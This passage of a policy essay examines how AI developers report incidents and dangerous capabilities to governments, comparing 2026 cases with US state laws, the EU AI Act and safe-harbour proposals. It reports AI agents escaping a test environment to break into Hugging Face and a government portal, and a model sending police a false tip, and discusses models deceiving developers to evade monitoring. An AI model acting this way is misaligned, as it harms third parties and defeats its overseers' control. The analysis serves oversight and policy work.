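A company may hide a danger to avoid a delayed release or a lawsuit, or advertise it to make the model sound powerful. It has the most reason to publicise impressive capabilities and the least to publicise a failure to control its own agents, so officials should expect to hear about control failures later.

In other ways companies are easier to watch than states. Congress can require them to file reports, hand over records and accept on-site inspectors, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts at power plants. It can also promise that a company's report won't be used against the company, a promise that would mean little to a foreign army. Companies also have auditors, customers and staff who may notice a problem and talk about it.

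### The record of 2026

In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Joseph Hoefer (2026) examines several of the year's cases for Tech Policy Press. Hoefer points out that there are at least three timelines to track in such a case. The most useful dates are when the event happened, when the developer learned of it, and when the affected organisation or its government learned of it.

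| Case in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete US visa applications | May to August | By early October | By early October |
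| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip | July | Late September | Early October |

In the Australian case, the agent gained access to data from Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, and to three other systems. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a Guardian report, dates OpenAI's notice to the government to "mid-September", slightly later than the date in the table. By the table's dates, twelve weeks passed between the event and the notice. OpenAI didn't know about the event for at least the first six weeks, then took between ten days and nearly six weeks to tell the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor and said the agent did not appear to have obtained citizens' personal data. If it had, those citizens would have gone those twelve weeks without knowing they needed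 to protect themselves.

The Philadelphia delay was different because nearly all of it passed before the company knew what had happened. Anthropic took about two months to notice that its model had sent the tip, then told the police within a week or two. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an event would have saved a few days at most.

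Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, so Hugging Face had to respond without knowing who the attacker was. Hugging Face is a technology company with security staff, but a small water utility might not have noticed such a break-in and would have depended entirely on the developer for a warning.

OpenAI was more forthcoming afterwards. In August it published a technical report on the break-in, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations, so readers could compare the company's account with two others. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. The State Department had not processed any of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

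CNA reported in November that OpenAI and other developers had disclosed a series of other breakouts by AI agents, often weeks or months after the event and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out. Nobody can calculate what share of incidents companies report promptly, because unreported incidents are missing from the count, including some that the companies may not have noticed themselves.

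### Noticing sooner

Slow detection and slow reporting need different remedies. On 16 October 2026, the NSA, CISA and the standards institute that houses CAISSI published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. They define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions, without instruction, that compromise its operator's limits. According to Hoefer, an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The practices also cover near misses and give companies a channel for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

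Keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what its agents did and holding drills would help a company notice problems sooner. So would giving outsiders a way to report problems, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. An agency that receives twenty strange applications could then ask the likely developers whether one of their tests has gone wrong, but only if it suspects that an AI system is involved.

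The practices do much less for capability warnings. If testers ask an agent to break into a test copy of the water software and it succeeds, it has followed its instructions, so the result is neither a control incident nor a near miss. There is also no victim to disclose it. Hugging Face could announce a break-in whether or not OpenAI did, but if the developer in the water example keeps its test result private, no outsider has a damaged system to investigate. A company that reports incidents well may therefore still not disclose what its models can do.

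### OpenAI's notice about Astra

OpenAI gave notice on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began giving the model to a limited set of organisations two days later.

OpenAI warned outsiders before it was sure, as an early-warning system requires. If it had waited for confirmation, they would have had two days' notice before the first release instead of 27. Even 27 days is less than the six weeks the water repair takes. But the version for general use refuses advanced hacking requests, so defenders have more than 27 days, provided the refusals hold.

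The notice is weaker evidence of how candid a company would be without outside scrutiny. OpenAI had discovered 18 days earlier that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and it was already under pressure to explain what its models could do. Customers also learn from a Critical rating that the model is unusually capable. To judge whether the notice was prompt, officials would need the date of the first test result that worried OpenAI's staff. A water company can do little with a rating alone, because its engineers need to know which software to repair.

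### The cryptography findings

The cryptography warnings of late 2026 concerned two separate sets of discoveries, which many people confused.

Anthropic published the first set of results on 30 November, in four papers on lattice cryptography, a branch of mathematics behind some of the new quantum-resistant encryption. Unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical way to attack it. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*, an Associated Press report, Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice concerned.

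Outsiders could check this claim. Before publishing, Anthropic gave the results to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a recently formed body of cryptographers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions. Nadim Kobeissi, a researcher in applied cryptography who also saw the work in advance, called it "deeply remarkable".

The second set consists of weaknesses in some of the encryption that now protects the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic reported them privately to the US government, and the White House commented on them on 3 December. In their joint statement of 5 December, which OpenAI published, the companies say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They add that the findings do not affect the new post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They do not name the affected encryption methods in the statement.

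On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, NSA, and CISA confirmed that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said in the same statement that they had reached their reassuring assessment of the threat "in consultation with these technology companies". Two competitors and three agencies vouch for the weaknesses, so their existence is well supported. Their severity is harder to judge, because the public assessment comes from the companies that found them and from officials who had consulted those companies.

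#### Warning the public without helping attackers

The NSA's guidance shows how an agency can warn people to act without revealing a flaw. It lists encryption methods that operators of the government's most sensitive systems should find and remove, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance does not say whether any of these methods is broken, so attackers can't tell from the list which are weak, if any. Operators should isolate and monitor systems they can't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

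The public message was much less clear. On the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", and the three agencies jointly denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, but Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how severe the problem was. Rumours had already spread that AI was about to settle "P versus NP", the question of whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. Bitcoin fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity firms rose.

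Part of the confusion came from timing. The lattice papers appeared two days before the agencies' warning, and Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the warning referred to the papers. The companies said the two were unrelated three days after the warning. Saying so earlier would have prevented a lot of speculation.

Speed also matters when an attack is still theoretical. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Anything they copy before an organisation upgrades its encryption may become readable once an attack works, so each week of delay can expose more data.

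Because the companies have withheld their discovery dates, outsiders can't tell how many weeks, if any, they lost. The dates might help a hostile state work out which generation of model made the discoveries. But the companies could give them in confidence to a congressional committee, or publish them once most systems have moved to the new standards.

### When reporting is worth a company's while

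A simple calculation shows what might make a company speak up. Let *R* be what a report would cost it in fines, lawsuits and lost business. Let *S* be what silence would cost if someone else found out, and *q* the probability that someone does. A company that considers only its own costs will report when:

*q × S > R*, or equivalently *q > R ÷ S*

Suppose a report would cost a company $20 million and a discovered cover-up would cost it $50 million. The company reports only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 40 per cent. If the government limits liability so that a report costs $5 million, the company reports whenever it thinks the chance is above 10 per cent. Without that limit, a penalty that raises the cost of a discovered cover-up to $200 million would have the same effect. Inspectors, independent researchers and employees who speak out also encourage reporting by making discovery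 more likely.

It is harder to get firms to report dangerous capabilities than incidents. An outsider might have only a 5 per cent chance of learning an unreleased model's test result. The main cost of reporting the result may also be a delayed release, which protection from lawsuits would not remove. At those odds, if the delay would cost $200 million, the penalty for silence would have to exceed $4 billion to make reporting the cheaper choice. Liability relief can therefore do more to encourage incident reports than capability warnings.

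These figures are invented, and companies don't act on such calculations alone. Some of their staff would report a danger to the water supply whatever the consequences, and a company that wants officials to trust it can benefit a lot from a reputation for honesty.

### SIF's offer of liability relief

In October 2026 SIF threatened developers with unspecified consequences if they did not report incidents and repair the harm. MeriTalk quotes Clayton as saying, "if your product does that, you are responsible". On 12 November SIF changed its approach and advised government agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension.

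Press accounts disagree about whom the liability relief would protect. Bloomberg's account, published in Arabic by Shorouk News as *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, presents it as an incentive for AI companies to report serious incidents, citing an unnamed official who said old enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing important information. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes protection for companies that suffer attacks because AI overwhelmed their defences. The French site LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) interprets it as covering AI companies whose models carry out the attacks.

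Geller's reading, that the new protection is meant for victims of attacks, has the best support. He quotes a passage about organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which fits victims much better than attackers. CNA similarly cites a White House statement about encouraging operators of critical infrastructure to come forward. A water company that reported a break-in would then have less to fear from regulators, but the developer whose model broke in would get no new protection. Officials would learn more about past attacks but little more about the models that made them possible.

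Even on the broadest reading, SIF advises agencies and cannot bind the courts, state governments or private plaintiffs, so a company that mainly fears lawsuits from its customers has little new reason to come forward. Twelve months is also short, and a company may hesitate to put its mistakes in writing if the agency's forbearance could end before the investigation does.

#### The case for safe harbours

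A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions, such as reporting promptly. Supporters argue that without one, companies will let their lawyers remove anything useful from a report. Hoefer explains that a candid report may set out exactly what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. These details help anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but they could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much.

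Aviation offers a precedent. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes names before it passes on the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintended violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received well over a million reports, many about near misses that no investigator would otherwise have heard of.

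Removing names from reports protects the reporter less in AI than in aviation, where thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake. Perhaps five companies could have written a particular report on a frontier model, so anonymity would protect a developer very little. The developer would have to trust the legal protection for reporting.

#### The case that they excuse negligence

Critics object that a company that expects forgiveness will take less care. Suppose better monitoring would cost a developer $1 million and cut the chance of a serious incident by ten percentage points. If an incident costs the developer $20 million, the monitoring saves it $2 million on average, so it is worth buying. If forgiveness lowers the cost of an incident to $5 million, the monitoring saves only $500,000, and a company that considers only its own costs won't buy it. Forgiveness doesn't reduce the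 harm to the people whose systems the company's AI agents enter.

In the 2026 record, slow detection caused much of the delay, so a safe harbour that made companies report faster but monitor less could delay warnings to officials overall.

The disagreement depends largely on what the law protects. The law could stop officials and plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but leave the company liable for the event. The company would still have reason to take care, and a victim could still sue with evidence from elsewhere. In AI, however, most of the evidence is in the developer's own logs. If a report describes the logs and the law shields everything in it, a victim may be unable to prove their case. A workable rule would have to shield the company's analysis of what went wrong while leaving the logs open to the courts.

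Lawmakers could also combine relief with penalties. A company that reported an event within three days would get protection, while one that hid it would pay much more. Both would still have to compensate the victim. Reckless conduct would not be protected, just as deliberate violations are not in aviation.

Australia is considering stricter rules. In response to the Services Australia incident, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and promised a new AI safety regulator. According to UA.News, the recommendations include considering mandatory incident reporting within a fixed time, penalties for gross non-compliance and a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. Such an offence would give developers a strong reason to take care, but it might also make engineers reluctant to write down their doubts, since an honest memo could become evidence in a prosecution.

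### The 2015 Act and confidentiality

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields American companies from lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators", such as a description of a software flaw or a method of attack, in the way the Act prescribes. The Act also exempts what they give the government from freedom-of-information releases and restricts how regulators may use it. CNA adds that the Act protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping laws.

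The Act suits some AI warnings better than others. In the water example, it clearly covers information about the flaw in the control software. It is less clear whether it covers the finding that the model lets a person with no hacking skill exploit that flaw. A discovery that a model can help someone design a pathogen does not concern a cyber threat. Congress could extend the protection to capability findings, but would first have to define them.

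The Act has also become an unreliable basis for long-term arrangements. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and its expiry date later moved from 30 September 2026 to December. If it lapses again, companies may still share information, but their lawyers will have to consider privacy, competition and disclosure law for each exchange. An engineer who could have sent a finding the same day might wait a week for permission.

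Confidentiality can encourage candour, but it should not keep a warning from the people it concerns. A report on the Philadelphia tip could be kept out of the newspapers but given at once to the police, who might otherwise have spent hours on a false lead. In the water example, the coordinator can withhold the developer's name and test methods from the utilities but must tell them which software is open to attack. Whoever holds confidential findings must also keep them secure. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to their cryptography findings and tightened security around their most capable models. CBS News points out that intruders might steal such discoveries from the companies.

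### Employees who speak up

If a developer keeps a danger to itself, its staff may be the only people who can warn an official. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. An engineer who reports that a model can break into water systems, for example, may be describing something legal.

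The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. A month earlier, OpenAI had dropped exit terms of this kind. Under those terms, departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company.

California has since partly met these demands. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A safety tester who found the water-system result would probably be protected, but a programmer on another team who came across it in a shared folder might not be, even though she may have less to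 lose by reporting it.

Whistleblowing also has risks. An employee may misread a test, fail to mention safeguards or have a grudge against a manager. If she goes to a newspaper, attackers may learn about an unrepaired flaw at the same time as the utilities. The law can reduce both problems by protecting her if she reports to a designated official who can keep the finding secret, ask the company for its test records and have the government repeat the test. The official also needs to protect her identity, because perhaps only six people at the company have seen the result.

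Protection of this kind has most of its effect before anyone uses it, because a manager who knows that any of those six people could safely call CISA has less reason to expect a finding to stay secret. The company may then decide to report it first. A capability finding has no victim to report it, so this protection may be the easiest way to make discovery more likely. It can't help with events that nobody inside the company has noticed, as was the case with the false tip in Philadelphia between July and late September.

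## What current reporting laws catch and miss

A developer can obey every reporting law in force in the United States without telling officials about a dangerous capability before release. California, New York and Illinois mainly require reports of events that have already killed or injured people or caused enormous damage. The European Union's rules cover more kinds of event. Both the state and EU rules include provisions that could alert officials to a dangerous capability, but none works quickly or reliably.

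### The duties compared

California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

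The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out how developers can comply.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Are models used only inside the company covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
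| California, SB 53 | "Frontier developers", who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours from having reason to believe that one has occurred | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | Yes |
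| EU AI Act, incidents | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Doubtful before the model is on the EU market |
| EU AI Act, notification | Providers of general-purpose models | A model meets the systemic-risk condition, or the provider learns that it will | Two weeks | European Commission | Only if the model is meant for the EU market |

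The American entries are based on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the engrossed bill, which predates the signed law. All three states also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports go to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police.

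The three states define a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

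A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

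Of the four triggers, only deception can apply before serious harm occurs. If a foreign intelligence agency stole the weights of the model in the water example, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt or the damage became catastrophic. By then the utilities would have lost the weeks they needed for the repair.

San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* reports that California lawmakers weakened the duty to report hacking so that it applies only when someone suffers physical harm. New York's bill at that time also covered potential serious harm, but the final RAISE Act adopts California's wording. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will influence AI governance elsewhere.

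New York's deadline is shorter than California's. It can also start when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred, so the developer cannot delay its report until it is certain. But a short deadline is useful only if the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident.

The American fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's penalty clause mentions only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. The EU can fine a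 provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

All three states require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models, normally every three months. Developers must do this even if no incident has occurred, so officials could learn about dangerous capabilities in a model that hasn't been released.

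The water-system finding may or may not appear in such a summary, which covers risks from the company's own use of the model. The finding belongs there if the developer fears that its agents might attack a real utility during a test, but the developer can reasonably leave it out if it fears only what hackers will do after release. The danger must also meet the legal definition of catastrophic, so a model that could cut off a small town's water for a day would not qualify.

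How soon a summary could include the break-in depends on the developer's reporting schedule. The developer confirms the break-in on 30 March. A summary due the next day could include it, but if the company sent its last one on 15 March, the next is due on 15 June, two weeks after the release. California also lets the developer choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the state in writing, while in New York and Illinois, officials must agree to it.

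A summary may go no further than the office that receives it. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports and expressly allows the state to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but neither provision mentions summaries. An official in Sacramento who reads in a summary about a danger to water systems might find another legal basis for calling CISA, but she would probably consult a lawyer first. New York's law avoids this problem by listing summaries among the documents that its office may send to other government bodies.

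From 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a redacted report. In the engrossed text, the audit covers only the section on the safety framework and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the auditor need not check whether the developer reported them all.

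### Notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission when its general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider has two weeks to give notice, starting when the model meets the condition or when the provider learns that it will.

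Developers know a training run's computing power in advance, so this notice can arrive very early. Suppose the developer in the water example decides on 1 November to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It would have to notify the Commission by 15 November, four and a half months before its testers confirm the break-in and earlier than any American state would hear about the model.

But the notice contains little information about how dangerous the model is. The provider has to show that the model meets the condition, which it can do with a figure for computing power. It does not have to send test results, and in November it has none. Every leading model exceeds the threshold, so the notice mainly helps the AI Office plan its tests.

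Test results reach the AI Office later, in a "model report" on the model's risks and safeguards. Developers that follow the Code normally submit this report by the time they place the model on the market, so the water finding could arrive on 1 June, the day of release.

### The qualified alert

Article 90 contains the provision that most resembles a conventional warning. The AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, and the panel can send the office a "qualified alert". It needs only a reason to suspect danger, so it can act before any harm has occurred and without the developer's consent. The procedure has six steps:

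1. Panel members notice a possible danger, for example in published test results. If they need more information, they can ask the Commission to request it from the provider.
2. The panel decides whether it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk.
3. The panel writes an alert that gives its reasons, the relevant facts and a contact at the provider.
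4. The Commission informs the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then demand documents from the provider.
5. The AI Office may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model.
6. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission may ask the provider to reduce the risk. It may also restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

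An alert of the second kind can also make up for a missing notification. If a developer reached frontier performance with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the panel could alert the AI Office and the Commission could designate the model as one with systemic risk. This could matter more as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability.

In the water example, a panel member might read in April that a similar model had broken into industrial control software. She could ask for the developer's test records, and the panel could issue an alert if the records confirmed her suspicion. However, Article 90 does not require the Commission to act on an alert and sets no deadline for a response. Each step might take several weeks, and the utilities must begin their repair by 20 April.

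It is unclear whether the panel has ever issued an alert. The online summary of *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the think tank GovAI, describes how the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach and mentions no alert. This is only weak evidence that the panel hasn't issued one, because Article 90 does not require anyone to publish alerts. Before August 2026, the Commission also had little power to enforce a response to an alert.

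### The Hugging Face breach under both systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. GovAI reports that OpenAI did notify EU authorities.

The definitions explain most of the difference. The breach looks like conduct that SB 53 lists under catastrophic risk, since agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But nobody died or suffered a reported injury, there was no sign of $1 billion in damage, and the breach did not involve anyone using stolen model weights to injure people. That rules out three of the four triggers.

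It is less clear whether the deception trigger applied. SB 53 exempts evaluations only from that trigger, and only when the test was designed to provoke deception. This exception is narrower than Mission Local suggests when it describes the law as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. A test of hacking skill does not clearly qualify. OpenAI might have had to report the breach if the agents had deliberately deceived it to get round its controls and the deception had also shown a materially increased catastrophic risk, but not if they merely escaped its notice.

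The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition as California's, so they would have produced the same result despite their 72-hour deadline.

A "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act includes serious harm to people's health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition has no minimum number of victims and no billion-dollar threshold. Under the Code, a developer should report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July.

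OpenAI may have had no legal duty to send its notice. GovAI's summary does not give the date of the notice or the provision under which OpenAI sent it, and the AI Act excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A company that disagreed with the Commission about its duties could cite that exclusion to avoid reporting a breach during a test. The EU also does not require independent investigations of incidents or require developers to share the lessons with each other.

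Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote SB 53, called the gap in California's law a mistake. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That requirement would have applied to the July breach, but monitoring alone doesn't inform anyone outside the company, so lawmakers would also have to require developers to report what they find.

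### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wants American states and the EU to make seven changes, each of which addresses a weakness that the incidents of 2026 exposed.

| Recommendation | Gap it would close |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | State laws mostly wait for death, injury or catastrophic damage |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Developers can argue that an event in a test falls outside the rules |
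| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Developers decide what outside investigators may examine |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | A victim may not know whom to ask about an attack |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators may find that the relevant logs no longer exist |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | Companies fear that a report will become evidence against them |
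| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | A developer can file a report and change little, while its competitors repeat the mistake |

The demand for independent investigations is especially well supported. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted appropriately on what it knew and when. An official would need that information before deciding whether to trust the company's next warning.

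Several of the other measures depend on preserving data. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but its incident rules contain no similar duty to keep logs of what an agent did. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and learns of an incident two months after it happened, even an independent investigator may be unable to reconstruct it.

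Sharing lessons would also speed up learning considerably. California must start publishing annual reports on critical safety incidents in January 2027, New York in 2028 and, under the engrossed text, Illinois in 2029. These reports will combine incidents and leave out names. The law doesn't require them to cover events below the threshold, so California's first report could omit the Hugging Face breach.

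These changes would catch many more incidents, but not the water-system finding, because a test that goes as planned is neither an incident nor a near miss. To catch it, lawmakers would need to add a separate reporting trigger for capabilities, like the one in Representative Moran's federal bill.

### Proposals in California and Australia

California may go further than GovAI suggests. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that experts had developed under his September executive order. Random Lengths News outlines them:

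- The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of safety incident.
- Companies would need verified plans for containing a dangerous model and shutting it down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

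Independent testing during training comes closest to closing the capability gap. An outside tester could find the water-system break-in weeks before release, and would have less reason than the developer to keep quiet about it. But the outline does not specify whether testers would have to report alarming results to the state. Without that requirement, the finding might stay in a confidential report to the company.

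Wider incident reporting would close the gap that the Hugging Face breach revealed, if the new definition no longer depended on deaths or catastrophic damage. The power to order a shutdown would address a different weakness, since SB 53's reporting rules give the Office of Emergency Services information but no way to stop a model. Limits on self-improvement would address research inside a company that could become dangerous without producing a reportable event. All of these are still proposals. Newsom has already signed two related laws that could help supply the testers by setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors.

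Australia's proposals are less detailed. Its government has accepted all 18 recommendations of its review but has promised only to consider a legal duty to report. According to UA.News, that duty could cover improper behaviour by models and cyber incidents involving autonomous agents. Such a duty would probably have covered the case of the agent that got into the Medicare portal.

The government will also consider requiring AI companies to maintain safety controls at every stage of development, manage serious risks, notify the government promptly of incidents, allow independent assessments of their models, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changes in standards. In the Medicare case, prompt notice would have removed only the delay after OpenAI discovered the intrusion, while safety controls might have helped the company discover it sooner. Independent assessments could uncover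 dangerous capabilities, but, as in California, officials would learn of them only if assessors had to report them.

### Whether wider triggers would bury officials

A serious objection to wider reporting triggers is that they could produce more reports than officials can read. Near misses are much more common than disasters, and a company that runs millions of automated tests can produce many of them.

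Suppose five developers each run 100,000 agent tests a month, and in one test in 1,000 an agent tries to go beyond its limits. If each attempt counts as a near miss, officials would receive 6,000 reports a year. In a clearinghouse with the 15 staff that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, each person would have to handle 400 reports a year, or nearly two every working day. An urgent report could easily wait behind dozens of trivial ones.

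A narrower definition of a near miss would greatly reduce the number of reports. If only one attempt in 20 came close to causing harm outside the company, and developers had to report only those, officials would receive 300 reports a year, well within the 100 to 1,000 that O'Brien's team thought such an office could manage. The federal agencies' voluntary practices similarly count an event as a near miss only if it created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

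Supporters of reporting near misses reply that many small events can teach officials things that one large event cannot. Hoefer argues that near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. A collection of reports could show which safeguards catch agents that exceed their limits. It could also help reduce false alarms by showing which alarming behaviours in tests rarely lead to harm.

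For example, agents at each of five companies might escape through the same kind of badly configured network server about twice a year. Each company could treat its two cases as isolated mistakes, but an official who saw all ten would suspect a common weakness and could warn every developer to check its servers. She could make the connection only if the reports described the cause in comparable terms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The study uses a broad definition that includes near misses, and compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries.

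Lawmakers could also set different reporting rules for different events. A developer might have to report an intrusion into another organisation's systems within 72 hours, but send only a monthly table of escapes that its own safeguards stopped. Officials could count the entries without opening a case for each one. They would have to check a sample against the companies' logs, because a developer could otherwise hide an embarrassing event in the monthly table.

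Overload is a much weaker objection to a duty to report dangerous capabilities, because developers run full evaluations on relatively few models. If five companies each tested six models a year for four kinds of danger, and every test produced a report, officials would receive 120 reports a year.

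## Whether warnings lead to action

An official who gets 120 reports a year has time to read every one, but may still do nothing about the one that matters. In the water example, she learns on 1 April that a new model can break into the utilities' control software. The report may be too vague about who would attack, or when, for her to know what to do. Acting may cost money or anger the developer. A colleague she trusts may call the danger exaggerated, or no harm may have followed the last three reports of this kind.

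A warning may describe a danger without helping an official choose a response. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts seldom show how a decision would change the outcome. If an official hears that an attack on the water systems has a 20 per cent chance of happening, she still doesn't know whether a repair would cut that to 2 per cent or only to 19. She needs one estimate of the risk if the repair starts now and another if it waits until May.

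False alarms should make her more cautious about drastic responses, such as postponing the release, but not about minor ones, such as asking for a repair. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, puts the chance that the next alert is correct at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) after *n* false alarms in a row. After three, the chance is 20 per cent. Under the assumptions made earlier, postponing the release is justified only above 67 per cent, but asking for a repair is justified above about 1 per cent, so she should keep asking for repairs until she has had 99 false alarms in a row. If she stops reading the reports after three, she will miss alerts that would still justify a repair.

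### Betts on the limits of warning

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that intelligence failures are inevitable. In the best-known cases, he wrote, the crucial mistakes came most often from the decision-makers who received the analysis, sometimes from the analysts, and seldom from the people who collected the information.

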